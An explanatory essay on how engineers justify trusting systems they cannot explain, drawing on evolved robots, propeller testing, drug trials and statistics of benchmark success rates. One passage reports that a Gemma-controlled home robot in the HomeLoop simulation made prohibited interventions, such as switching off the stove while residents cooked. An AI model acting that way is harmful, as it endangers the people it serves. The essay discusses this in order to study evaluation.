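# Testing as a substitute for understanding: how engineers justify trust in systems they cannot explain

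## Why would anyone trust a machine they cannot explain?

Testing as a substitute for understanding is the practice of trusting a machine because of its measured results when nobody can derive its behaviour from a theory. Engineers usually have a predictive model, which is a theory or calculation they can use to predict how a design will behave, including in conditions they have not tried. They run tests largely to check that the model is right. But some machines work although the people who built them cannot say how, so engineers have to rely on tests where they would otherwise rely on theory. Examples include robots with evolved controllers and neural networks, which learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Whether test results can take the place of a theory, and for which decisions, is a question for engineering and statistics, and partly for philosophy.

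### Two office robots

In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) illustrate the problem with two short fictional stories about robots in an office building. The numbers in the stories are also invented.

In the first example, an engineer has to automate the mail rounds with a cart that follows lines painted on the floor. The client's wishes are vague. The cart should visit certain areas at least once per round, avoid getting stuck, and leave people enough room to walk past. The engineer has to turn those wishes into a track layout, and the only theory she needs is geometry. Before the cart moves, she can work out from the drawing where it will go and whether it will jam in a tight corner.

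The cart is a success, so the company's president asks for a robot that roams the research offices at night and clears away scraps of paper and empty drink cans, which seems to him a similar task. This time the engineer evolves the robot's behaviour instead of programming it. She reports to the board that in tests the robot cleaned up 72% of the garbage items it found on the floor. The president likes the figure and is ready to pay. The engineer does not mention that she is amazed the robot works. She has partial descriptions and educated guesses, but she cannot fully explain how its sensors, motors and control algorithms together make it find litter. If the client moves to another building or wants a different policy on what to throw away, she has no drawing to amend and has to evolve the robot again on site.

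Ronald and Sipper use the term "emergent engineering" for building with methods, such as evolution or neural networks, whose results the designer cannot fully explain.

The second story has a real precedent. In *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, Nolfi (1996) evolved controllers for a garbage-collecting robot. The robot was 55 mm across, with wheels and a gripper, and had to pick up five paper-covered cylinders in a walled arena of 60 by 35 cm and drop them outside the walls. Nolfi began with 100 neural networks, each a set of simple units joined by connections with random numerical weights. Each network drove a simulated robot and earned points for dropping cylinders outside, plus a much smaller reward for picking one up. Nolfi kept the 20 best networks, made five copies of each with small random changes to the weights, and repeated this for 1,000 generations.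 Nobody wrote a rule such as "turn towards the cylinder". He then loaded the winners into the physical robot. With the best of the five network layouts he tried, 7 of 10 evolved controllers cleared the arena without a mistake, compared with 1 or 2 of 10 for each of the other layouts.

### The gap between design and observation

Ronald and Sipper distinguish the cart from the garbage robot by whether the engineer can translate between two languages. She builds in a language of design, which covers track layouts for the cart and sensor readings, motor commands and weights for the robot. The client uses a language of observation, talking about mail that arrives and floors that are clean. The engineer can translate in both directions for the cart, but she can describe the evolved robot's design and behavior separately, often in great detail, and still not see how the design produces the behavior.

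Engineers can have full access to a system's workings and still be unable to explain it, as Nolfi's robot shows. Nolfi had every weight of every network. His best layout gave each motor two alternative sub-networks, or modules, that competed for control from moment to moment. He checked whether any module corresponded to a recognisable piece of the job, such as looking for a cylinder or avoiding a wall, and none did. In one of his most successful controllers, both modules for the right wheel took part in every phase that an onlooker would pick out. He also tabulated how that controller reacted in 14,400 situations (180 orientations, 20 distances, wall or cylinder ahead, gripper full or empty). The table covers everything the robot could sense about a nearby object at that level of detail, but reading it does not feel much like understanding the robot.

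Still, Nolfi could see from the table that the controller tended to switch modules where nearly identical sensor readings called for opposite actions. For example, the robot should approach a cylinder straight ahead when its gripper is empty but avoid it when the gripper is full. So "cannot explain" is a matter of degree, and most real systems fall somewhere between the mail cart and a system no one can explain at all.

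Whether a machine can be explained also depends partly on the observer. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed that a system counts as emergent if its behaviour surprises an observer who knows the full design, and still does after the observer has thought about it. A wall-following robot did not qualify, because its behaviour combines two simpler ones, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, and anyone who knows about those two can deduce the third. They thought simulated birds that flock realistically on three steering rules had been a clear case in 1987 but perhaps no longer were, since the technique had become routine in computer graphics. Surprise can therefore wear off through habit as well as through insight. The difference matters a good deal for trust, because a designer who has merely got used to her robot can predict no more about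 it than she could before.

### Degrees of surprise

Ronald and Sipper distinguish three degrees of surprise. The first is unsurprise, which is what a client expects of a mail cart. The second is unsurprising surprise, where the designer is surprised, but within well-defined bounds. For example, nobody quite knows how an evolved robot works, but everyone has planned on it working. They compare this to organising your own surprise birthday party. The third is surprising surprise, where the observer is "totally and utterly taken aback". In engineering this is nearly always bad news, as when a face scanner passes its laboratory tests but fails on its first day of use at an entrance.

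Commercial use of emergent methods depends on staying in the middle category. But the garbage robot's 72% is only a test result. It doesn't limit how far next month's figure could fall, or what else the robot might do at night besides missing a few cans. Ronald and Sipper write that emergent engineering "seeks to restrict itself" to unsurprising surprise, and they are right to describe this as an aim. A designer can claim bounded surprise only once she has some independent reason to believe in the bounds, and any attempt to put numbers on them has to start from that reason.

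In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, published a year earlier, Ronald and Sipper illustrated how people react without such a reason. They opened with a toy bridge designed by an evolutionary algorithm and asked whether the reader would walk across a bridge like it. "We think not," they answered. The bridge has no recognisable pillars, arches, frames, stays or cables, so it fails what they call the test of trust-by-familiarity, which people also routinely apply to unfamiliar food and new aeroplanes.

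The bridge is a slightly odd example for their purpose, because a predictive model of it exists. Funes and Pollack, who evolved such structures out of Lego bricks in the late 1990s, used a simulator that applied ordinary mechanics to compute the forces and stresses in each design and predict when it would fail. The bridge lacks only a familiar look. The garbage robot could easily be the reverse, a machine that looks like any other cleaning appliance but has no predictive model behind it. Familiarity and theory both produce trust, but a machine can have one without the other, which is a reason to be wary of how comfortable a machine makes people feel.

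### What a theory adds to a test

Ronald and Sipper argue that classical methods earn trust because they rest on well-understood theories whose limits engineers know. Emergent methods have no such known limits, so Ronald and Sipper consider "an extremely rigorous testing regime" the only acceptable way to gain confidence in a product built with them. In their view, a classical product needs only a little due-diligence testing before launch, but any technology that passes their test for emergence should prompt a stringent review of the testing itself.

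Engineers can test a device far less when they have a theory of how it works. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026), a single-author draft, explains why with a toy case. Suppose a program multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, they show only that those 120 entries are right, and any of the others could be wrong. Now suppose the program is meant to use a known method of multiplication that someone has proved correct for every pair of numbers. The same 120 tests now check whether the program follows the method. If it does, the proof covers all the untested pairs. On this view, engineers test a device mainly to gain confidence in a theory of it, because the theory also covers the cases they haven't tested.

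Worden then groups neural networks with the table. He argues that the only complete theory of a neural network is a list of its billions of weights, and that the only way to make predictions from that list is to run the network. When a network passes a test, he writes, "it has only passed that test case, and nothing more".

That last step seems too strong. The entries in a table of unknown origin may be unrelated to each other, but a trained network often handles inputs it was not trained on. Ronald and Sipper single out this ability as the surprising thing about networks that read handwriting. Even with the table, someone who tests randomly chosen pairs learns something about the share of wrong entries, though nothing about any particular untested entry. Worden's argument still supports a narrower but serious conclusion, that without a theory we cannot reason from passed tests to a guarantee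 about a given untested case. Most later work on this problem concerns how much statistics can establish about untested cases, short of a guarantee.

Ronald and Sipper call for a methodology that would let an engineer confidently tell management and clients that a design has been tested adequately. They do not specify how many trials to run, how to choose the offices for the garbage robot's tests, or how large a margin to leave between the measured rate and the promised one.

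Emergent methods cause two kinds of trouble. The first affects the engineer but not the customer. Evolution may fail to converge, or may take months of tuning. Nolfi's robots, for example, did not learn to steer around cylinders while carrying one. A penalty in the scoring did not help enough, so he had to put extra cylinders in their way during training. The second kind is odd behaviour after the sale, as with the handwriting recogniser in Apple's Newton, a pocket computer of the 1990s, which became a joke in a nationally syndicated comic strip. Rigorous testing turns the second kind of trouble into the first, because it reveals the odd behaviour before the product reaches the customer.

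Developers of today's large neural networks are in the same position as the garbage robot's designer, with far more at stake. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025, "We do not understand how our own AI creations work." He describes such systems as grown more than built. He was arguing for research into their inner workings, so he had some reason to stress the ignorance, and he also reported that researchers could by then trace a few of the steps in a model's reasoning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that companies and governments base highly consequential decisions about releasing models partly on tests of what the models can do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a further difficulty, which is that developers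 train these systems on a low-level objective, such as predicting the next word or word fragment, instead of building them line by line to a full description of the intended behaviour.

### The terms of a test

A specification describes what a system is supposed to do, and the cleaning robot's 72% is meaningless without one. "Clean the offices" is too vague. A usable specification, invented here for illustration, might be that by six in the morning no loose paper or drink can is left on the floor and the robot has moved nothing else. Even this is open to dispute, since a researcher may have left notes on the carpet on purpose. Nolfi's specification for the physical robot was more precise. The robot had to get all five cylinders outside the walls within 5,000 control cycles (each a tenth of a second) without crashing into a wall, trying to grasp a wall, or trying to release one cylinder on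 top of another.

Testers then need a way to decide whether the robot met the specification on a given occasion, which they call an oracle. It could be a person with a clipboard, a camera that counts items before and after, or a scale under the robot's bin. These can give different results for the same night's work, since the scale would count the weight of a stapler the robot picked up by mistake.

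The success rate is the share of trials in which the system met its specification. If each item the robot finds is one trial, and it finds 200 items and clears 144 of them (invented numbers again), its success rate is 72%. The meaning of the rate depends on what counts as a trial. Nolfi's 7 out of 10 counts controllers, so it measures how reliably his method produces a good robot, not how often any one of those robots will pick up a cylinder.

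Black-box testing means judging a system by its inputs and outputs, without using knowledge of its inner workings. The tester compares the litter the robot was given with the condition of the floor afterward. The name can mislead, because the tester may have the full list of the robot's weights and just not use it. People test mail carts this way too, but the cart's engineer also has her drawing as a reason for confidence, and the robot's engineer has no equivalent.

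All of these terms depend on the specification, which is the hardest part to supply in emergent engineering. Ronald and Sipper suspect that emergence enters engineering precisely because people want machines to do things they cannot really specify and can only recognise on sight. If so, the oracle for such a machine is somebody's judgement, and a figure like 72% measures how often that person was satisfied when they looked at the floor.

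## How have engineers built reliable things without a theory of them?

The designer of the garbage robot lacks both a firm specification and a theory. Engineers in older fields have often had a firm specification but no theory, and some of what they built was very reliable. The aeroplane propeller is probably the best-documented case.

An aircraft designer in 1916 knew she wanted a propeller that gave a certain pull at a certain speed for as little engine power as possible, but she could not calculate which shape would provide it. The existing theory treated the blade as a row of short wing sections and added up the forces on them, but to get usable numbers she had to correct for several effects that nobody could calculate well. *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory*, a report from the 1920s, still calls the state of these corrections "far from satisfactory". Shipbuilders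 had relied on rules of thumb for decades, but aircraft designers had less room for error, since a poor propeller that would still move a ship might keep an aeroplane from taking off.

### Forty-eight wooden propellers

William Durand and Everett Lesley, two engineers at Stanford University, could not calculate how propellers would perform, so they measured it. They built a wind tunnel in the winter of 1916–17 and spent much of the next decade testing propellers. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of engineering, later analysed their work in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). The Society for the History of Technology's *Walter Vincenti* recounts that he regarded engineering knowledge as quite different from the results of scientific research, and that propeller design was one of his five case studies.

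Vincenti calls the method parameter variation. The engineer repeatedly measures a device's performance while systematically changing the quantities that define its shape or running conditions. Vincenti traces the method to John Smeaton's experiments with model waterwheels in the 1750s.

Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* describes the first round of tests. He chose five features to define a propeller's shape. One was the pitch ratio. A propeller's pitch is the distance it would move forward in one turn if it were screwing through something solid, and the pitch ratio is that distance divided by the diameter. Durand picked three pitch ratios, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and two versions of each of the other four features. The pitch could be uniform or vary along the blade, the blade could be narrow or wide, its outline could be nearly straight or curved and tapering, and its driving face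 could be flat or cambered (curved). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, and the team shaped a three-foot model of each by hand from sugar pine.

They ran each model in the tunnel, mostly in a wind of about 30 or 40 miles an hour, and sped the propeller up in steps from zero thrust to 50 or 60 pounds. At each step they recorded the wind speed, the revolutions, the thrust, the torque (the twisting effort needed to turn the shaft) and the readings needed to calculate air density. Before and after each test they ran the machinery with a dummy hub in place of the propeller, so they could subtract friction from the torque.

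Finally, Durand converted the readings into coefficients, which are thrust and torque with the effects of size, air density and wind speed divided out. He plotted them as curves against the ratio V/ND, where V is the forward speed, N the revolutions per second and D the diameter. The ratio is the number of diameters the propeller moves forward in one turn.

An engineer could use these charts without knowing why one blade pulls harder than another. Durand gives the example of a propeller with the shape of model No. 1 but 8 feet across, turning 1,200 times a minute while moving forward at 72 miles an hour, 3,000 feet up. Its V/ND is 0.66, where the two curves give coefficients of 0.685 and 0.970. A few multiplications then give a thrust of 347 pounds, a torque of 393 pound-feet, a power of 89.5 horsepower and an efficiency of about 74%.

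The tests also produced some general rules. Narrow blades were mostly more efficient than wide ones, and flat faces more efficient than cambered ones. But when the propeller moved forward much less per turn than its pitch, some of the wide cambered blades were slightly more efficient than the narrow ones. Durand could notice this because he had tested combinations of features instead of changing one feature at a time from a single design. He did not explain the exceptions, and a designer using the charts did not need an explanation. In *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II*, Durand and Lesley went on to test 16 models with other forms, sections or pitch ratios.

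Vincenti sees the great strength of parameter variation as giving engineers solid design data where they have no useful quantitative theory. This is right, but Durand still relied on some theory. Although he had no predictive model of a blade, he knew a good deal about which quantities could matter, and he needed this knowledge to apply results from a model propeller to an aeroplane.

### From the model to the aeroplane

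Tests on three-foot propellers don't by themselves show how full-size propellers will behave, so Durand needed a similarity law, a rule for when a model and an original of the same shape will behave alike.

He listed some fifteen quantities that might affect a propeller. If the model and the original have exactly the same shape, one length (the diameter) stands in for all the geometry. Durand then used the fact that both sides of an equation must have the same units, and arrived at a formula of this form:

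thrust = air density × D² × V² × (a number that depends on five ratios)

The first ratio is V/ND. The other four compare the viscosity of the air with the propeller's size and speed, the speed of sound with the speed of flight, the stiffness of the blade with the forces that bend it, and the density of the blade with that of the air. According to the formula, the unknown number is always the same for two propellers if all five ratios are the same. The formula does not give that number, but an engineer can measure it on one propeller and use it for the other.

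But all five ratios match only if the model is as big as the original. To match the viscosity ratio of the 8-foot propeller at 72 miles an hour, a 3-foot model needs a wind of 192 miles an hour, because diameter times speed has to stay the same. Matching the speed-of-sound ratio requires a wind of 72 miles an hour. Durand did not try to match viscosity, arguing that the air around a propeller is so turbulent that viscosity hardly matters. He also treated the compression of the air and the bending of the blades as small enough to neglect in many cases, which left only V/ND to match. Under this simplified law, a 3-foot model in a 40-mile-an-hour wind matches the 8-foot propeller when it turns about 1,780 times a minute, and the full-size thrust is (8/3)² × (72/40)², or about 23, times the model's thrust in air of the same density.

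Durand acknowledged that abstract reasoning could not show that the neglected effects were harmless, so the law had to be justified by experience. He asked for careful tests comparing models with full-size propellers.

Lesley ran such tests in 1924, flying five propellers on a VE-7 biplane in Virginia, while Durand tested matching models in California, mounted in front of a model of the aeroplane's nose and wings. Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model*, reported that the propellers' efficiencies in flight were close to those of the models, but thrust and power were 6 to 10% higher in flight, about 8% on average. Efficiency depends on thrust divided by power, so these two errors largely cancel, and comparing efficiency alone would have made the models look more accurate than they were.

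The flight measurements were not very precise either. Lesley could not measure thrust directly. He found the aeroplane's drag by gliding with the propeller giving almost no thrust, then calculated the thrust in powered flight from that drag and the angle of the flight path. An error of half a degree in the angle could shift the thrust by 17 pounds, in some cases 4% of the total. The engine, which served as the power gauge, lost about 3.5% of its power between the first calibration and the last. Durand and Lesley still thought the 8% gap was too large and consistent to be an accident, though a few later model tests narrowed it.

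Soon afterwards Crowley and Mixson (1927), in *Characteristics of Five Propellers in Flight*, found that propellers were consistently less efficient in flight than in model tests, probably mainly because of higher tip speeds. Air resists differently when a blade tip gets near the speed of sound, so this looks like one of the effects that Durand had neglected. His simplified law was accurate to within several per cent where those effects were small, but engineers needed full-size tests to find out where they were no longer small. Theory partly caught up in 1929, more than ten years after Durand's first charts. Larrabee notes in a lecture on propeller design that Goldstein confirmed that year an approximate calculation by Prandtl, which covers a practically important class of propellers.

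### An allowance for ignorance

A designer can usually accept a propeller that pulls 8% harder than expected. Where an error of that size could kill someone, engineers apply a factor of safety, which is the load that would break a part divided by the largest load they expect it to carry.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that samples of a rope break at 6,000 kg and that a hoist will use the rope to lift 1,000 kg, giving a factor of safety of 6. The engineer worries that a bad batch might be 20% weaker than the samples, that wear might remove a quarter of the remaining strength, and that a jerk might raise the load by half. A worn rope from a bad batch would break at 6,000 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 3,600 kg, and the jerked load would be 1,500 kg. Together, these problems would reduce the factor of safety to 2.4, leaving a margin for problems she has not thought of. She can choose the original factor of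 6 without a theory of how ropes fail, but she needs some record of how they have failed in the past.

Engineers can use a smaller safety factor as they learn more. Aircraft designers typically use 1.5 for the structure because extra weight burns more fuel, and they compensate for the thin margin with far more analysis and testing than a hoist gets.

This kind of margin works only when engineers know what kind of increase would cause a failure. A sound rope that holds 6,000 kg will also hold 1,000 kg. Engineers can't give the garbage robot a sixfold margin against throwing out a researcher's notes, because that mistake doesn't come from increasing some load beyond its ordinary level.

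### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Medicine relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons on a much larger scale. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation, and researchers still disagree about how lithium stabilizes mood in people with bipolar disorder. Since 1962, American law has required manufacturers to show in well-controlled studies that a new drug is effective, but does not require them to explain why.

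In the usual study, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo. Since only chance decides who gets which, a large difference in outcomes between two large groups is very probably due to the drug. The researchers can draw that conclusion without a theory of the disease, and even when it contradicts a theory that everyone finds convincing.

This happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). In the 1980s cardiologists knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed extra beats. It seemed to follow that the drugs would save lives, and many doctors were already prescribing them for that reason. The CAST researchers first tried the drugs openly on each patient, looking for one that suppressed the extra beats. If they found one, they randomly assigned the patient to that drug or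 a matching placebo. So before the comparison began, they had already confirmed the first half of the theory, that the drugs suppressed extra beats, for every patient in it.

The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989, well ahead of schedule. Echt and colleagues published the full results in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs more than doubled the death rate, probably by provoking more dangerous rhythms. They did suppress the extra beats, so both would have passed a test that used a heart monitor as its oracle.

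Vincenti had seen something similar as a young research engineer. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti (2001) recalls testing triangular wings at about one and a half times the speed of sound in the late 1940s. Allen Puckett had calculated that moving the thickest part of such a wing forward could greatly reduce its drag. Vincenti's team built one wing that was thickest halfway back and another that was thickest only 20% of the way back. The second wing had more drag than the first, although Puckett's calculations predicted less.

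The team found out why by coating the wings with a glycerin mixture, which dries faster under turbulent air than under smooth air. The wing with the forward ridge had smooth flow over only about a quarter of its surface, compared with about three quarters for the other wing, and turbulent flow causes more friction. Puckett had calculated the drag from air pressure and left out friction, so he missed that moving the ridge forward lowered the pressure drag but increased the friction. The theory behind the drugs in CAST was also correct about the effect it covered but missed a larger one. A partial theory like this may be more dangerous than none, since people with no theory probably wouldn't have prescribed the drugs before testing them.

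### Why these methods worked

Durand had only five features to vary, with two or three values each, so he had to carve 48 models. Twenty features with just two values each would have required 1,048,576. The similarity law saved him even more work, because he did not have to repeat the tests for every diameter, altitude and flying speed.

Durand could also count on thrust changing smoothly with V/ND, so a designer could read a value off the curve between two measured points. He trusted this smoothness enough to use it to check his own workmanship. When he tested four propellers built to the same shape, from 30 to 48 inches across, the results for three fell on one curve and those for the 36-inch propeller lay slightly above it. He concluded that its shape was probably a little off.

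Physical things do change behavior suddenly. A thin column stands straight under a growing load until it buckles, and the air over Vincenti's wings turned turbulent at a point that was extremely hard to predict. But engineers often know what kind of sudden change to look for, and they use margins to stay well away from it.

Medicine meets these conditions rather badly. Patients differ in thousands of ways, and nobody can reliably interpolate from one patient to the next. Drug trials compensate with random assignment and large numbers of patients, but they produce a weaker result, an average for people like those in the trial. Doctors can still keep a safety margin in the dose. With lithium, the gap between a useful dose and a poisonous one is narrow, so they check the level in the patient's blood.

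### Does the analogy hold for software and trained networks?

Littlewood and Strigini, software reliability specialists best known for showing how little confidence a feasible amount of testing can provide, pointed out in the early 1990s that software does not respond smoothly to changes in its input. A bridge that carries a heavy lorry will carry a lighter one, but a program can follow a completely different path when a single digit of its input changes, so success on one input may be no evidence of success on a nearly identical one.

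Suppose a programmer forgot about leap years when writing a garbage robot's timetable. The robot cleans on 28 February and 1 March but stays in its dock on 29 February. Anyone who interpolated between the two nights when it worked would have expected it to work on the 29th too. A factor of safety would not have helped either, because the robot was not close to any limit on the nights when it worked.

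That settles the matter for ordinary programs, I think most engineers would agree, but a trained network is a less clear case.

Most networks consist of multiplications, additions and simple continuous functions, so a small enough change in the input always produces a small change in the numerical output, as it does with a propeller but not with a timetable.

Even a change too slight for people to see may not be small enough. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that such changes to a photograph's pixels could make image-recognition networks mislabel it. Researchers have since trained networks to resist these changes, and for some networks they can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the label. These proofs usually cover only very small changes, and the defences have reduced the problem without removing it.

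Most systems also turn a network's smoothly varying outputs into a choice, which a small change in input can flip. This happened in Nolfi's controllers whenever they switched modules between two nearly identical sensor readings. With language, a small change in wording may not be a small change in meaning, since adding "not" to an instruction reverses what it means.

Averages are much more predictable. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text. They found that the average error in predicting the next piece of text fell along a smooth curve as the models, the data and the computing power grew. This is almost exactly Durand's method of parameter variation, including the use of small models to predict large ones. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that it had predicted the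 model's final average error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

A curve like that is little help in predicting how the model will answer a particular question. Littlewood and Strigini's warning therefore still applies to a network's individual responses, even where its average performance is smooth enough to extrapolate. The garbage robot's engineer might reasonably expect next week's cleaning rate in the same offices to be close to this week's, but she has much weaker grounds for assuming that a robot that behaved well beside one desk will behave well beside the next.

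## What does a measured success rate tell us?

The 72% success rate that Ronald and Sipper give their garbage robot covers only the items it finds. The company's president probably takes it to mean that his offices will be 72% clean, but they may end up much dirtier.

### What the 72% leaves out

Suppose the floor had 400 pieces of litter on it, and the robot found 200 and cleared 144. (All numbers for this robot, here and below, are invented.) It cleared 72% of the litter it found, but only 36% of the litter on the floor. Suppose it also carried off 16 things that people wanted to keep. Its bin then holds 160 objects, of which 144, or 90%, are litter. A salesman could truthfully quote any of these three percentages for the same night's work.

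"Finds" is also hard to define for a machine that nobody can explain. When the robot drives past a can, its sensors may have missed the can, or they may have registered it and the controller steered away anyway. In a conventional robot, the engineer could check whether the program had set a "can detected" flag. An evolved controller like Nolfi's may contain nothing equivalent, so she has to define finding by the robot's behaviour, such as coming within 10 centimetres of a can. If she tightens that to 5 centimetres, some failures no longer count as finds, and the success rate rises although the robot has not changed. She would do better to scatter a known number of items and divide the successes by that number.

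### How the oracle and the scoring rule change the number

Errors in the oracle can also change the measured success rate. Suppose a ceiling camera is used to check which items are gone, and the robot leaves 28 of every 100 items, including 7 that have rolled under desks. The camera can't detect those 7, so the measured rate is 79% when the true rate is 72%. More nights of testing would not correct this, because the same error occurs every night.

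Human help can mislead an oracle in a similar way. According to the survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the company 1X sells its NEO home robot with remote supervision by a company expert, who takes over chores the robot cannot yet do alone. An owner who checks only whether the laundry got folded would credit the robot with the expert's work.

A measured success rate also depends on the scoring rule, and more than one rule can be reasonable. The 72% counts each item separately, but a client might care only whether a room is completely clean in the morning. If a room has 14 items on the floor and the robot has a 72% chance of clearing each one, independently of the others, its chance of clearing them all is 0.72^14, or about 1%.

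Real tests show the same effect, though less dramatically. BEHAVIOR is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made up of 100 household chores for simulated robots. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports the results of one system that attempted each chore ten times. It completed the whole chore in 454 of the 1,000 runs, or 45.4%. With partial credit for unfinished chores, it scored 0.64 out of 1. It completed 88 of the 100 chores at least once. Readers who saw only one of these three results would judge the robot rather differently depending on which one it was.

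A success rate also depends on the software around the system. General-purpose AI models can now control robots through a harness, software that feeds the model camera images and passes its commands to the robot. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a set of robot-control tests for such models, switching harnesses changed a model's success rate by up to 12 percentage points. The success rate therefore applies to the model and harness together, and a buyer who gets the model with a different harness is getting an untested combination.

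### What an average hides

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a second BEHAVIOR entry, which used a single trained controller for all the chores. By the team's own count, it averaged 0.39 with partial credit, but it scored at least 0.75 on 13 chores and zero on 8. How useful the robot would be to a household therefore depends on which chores the household needs done.

An average also counts every failure alike. A garbage robot that leaves 28 of 100 cans where they lie scores 72%, and so does one that leaves 27 and pushes another against an electric heater. A robot that throws out a researcher's notes loses no points for it, because the notes weren't among the items to clear.

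Robot competitions have had this weakness for years. In *Trust in Robot Benchmarking and Benchmarking for Trustworthy Robots*, Thoduka, Nair and colleagues (2024) point out that some competitions deduct points for faults such as collisions, but a robot can collide with things and still do well on the task. They object that such penalties measure safety only indirectly, and they want organisers to test for it explicitly.

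*HomeLoop* (2026) shows why harmful actions should be counted separately from task failures. In this simulation, an AI model controls a robot and the connected devices of a home while residents go about their day. The researchers kept a list of prohibited interventions, such as switching off the stove while somebody is cooking. Google's Gemma model made none of these in the main test house, but it made them in 15 episodes in ten other homes. It switched off the stove in seven of the eight homes where the researchers ran the cooking task. A record of only passes and fails would not have distinguished this from leaving a cup on a table.

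So the garbage robot's engineer should report harmful acts separately, and per night instead of per item, because a night is the period in which the robot has the chance to do harm. (If she has seen none at all, she needs a different calculation to say how rare they must be.)

### How much of the 72% could be luck?

Suppose the engineer has settled the specification, the oracle and the scoring rule, and the robot passes 72 of 100 items. She still has to ask how it would do on another 100.

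The usual starting point is the binomial model. It treats each item as a toss of a biased coin, which comes up "cleared" with a fixed but unknown chance p, whatever happened with the other items. The chance of exactly k successes in n trials is then

(number of ways to choose k trials out of n) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The measured success rate typically differs from the true rate p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error, where n is the number of items tested. For p = 0.72 and n = 100, this is 4.5 percentage points. A noticeably worse robot can therefore score this well by luck, and one with a true rate of 65% would succeed on 72 or more items in about 9% of such tests.

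Engineers want to reason in the other direction, from the result to the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced it. Edwin Wilson, an American mathematician, published a good method in 1927. His interval contains every possible true rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from that same p. The value 1.96 makes this a 95% interval, which means that if the engineer repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Each end of the interval is called a confidence bound.

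For 72 successes in 100 trials, the Wilson interval runs from about 62.5% to 79.9%. If the true rate were 62.5%, the standard error would be 4.8 points, and the observed 72% would be 1.96 standard errors above the true rate. For 720 successes in 1,000 trials, the interval is 69.1% to 74.7%. Ten times as many trials make the interval only about three times narrower, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. If the contract promises 70%, neither test rules out that the robot falls short.

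A simpler method calculates a standard error from the observed share and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors on either side of that share. For 72 successes in 100 trials, it gives nearly the same interval as Wilson's. But for a robot that clears 10 items out of 10, it gives an absurd interval of 100% to 100%, while Wilson's runs from 72% to 100%.

### Ten rooms are not a hundred trials

The binomial model assumes that the robot's result on each item is independent of its results on the others. If the engineer scatters 10 items in each of 10 rooms, this is probably false. One room may have a dark carpet that the robot's sensors misread, or chairs it cannot get between, and then it will fail on most of the items in that room.

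Statisticians measure this with the within-room correlation. It is 0 if two items in the same room are no more alike in their results than items from different rooms, and 1 if each room succeeds or fails as a whole. When every room has m items and the correlation is r, n items carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. The divisor comes from adding up variances. Each item contributes its own variance plus a share r for each of the m − 1 items that rise and fall with it. With 10 items per room and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the engineer's 100 items are worth about 27. The Wilson interval for 72% of 27 items runs from about 53% to 85%.

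The table shows that adding more litter to the same rooms hardly helps. The success rate is 72% in all four tests, with an assumed correlation of 0.3 in the last three.

| Invented test | Worth in independent items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, all independent | 100 | 62.5% to 79.9% |
| 100 items, 10 in each of 10 rooms | 27 | 53% to 85% |
| 1,000 items, 100 in each of 10 rooms | 33 | 55% to 84% |
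| 1,000 items, 10 in each of 100 rooms | 270 | 66% to 77% |

The engineer won't know the correlation in advance, and ten rooms give her only a rough estimate of it. But she can at least calculate each room's success rate and see how much the rates differ.

Developers of language models have the same problem with written tests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic noted that many tests ask several questions about the same passage, so a model that misreads the passage gets several answers wrong at once. On some popular tests, accounting for this made the standard error more than three times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with fewer than a ninth as many independent questions. He also recommended comparing two models question by question instead of by their averages, because the same questions tend to be hard for both and this shared difficulty then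 cancels out. The garbage robot's engineer could do the same by running two versions on identically littered floors.

Miller relied on a standard approximation that needs plenty of data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argued in 2025 that developers should not use it with fewer than a few hundred questions, because it makes the error bars too narrow, often by a lot. Robot tests usually have fewer trials than that. The real-arm experiments in *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), for example, use three trials per task for each method. If all three succeeded, the Wilson interval would still reach down to 44%.

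### The best of many

Evolution produces many candidates, and an engineer shows her client the best one. Sipper (2000), in *A Success Story or an Old Wives' Tale?*, imagines two papers about evolving robotic pigs that fly. In one paper, 853 of 1,000 evolutionary runs produce a flying pig, and in the other, only one run does. Sipper thinks both papers should be accepted, although referees would reject the second as statistically insignificant. When engineers want a good example of a familiar kind of thing, such as a conventional bridge, they are right to demand a method that works most of the time. A single success is enough for a flying robotic pig because nobody has ever built one.

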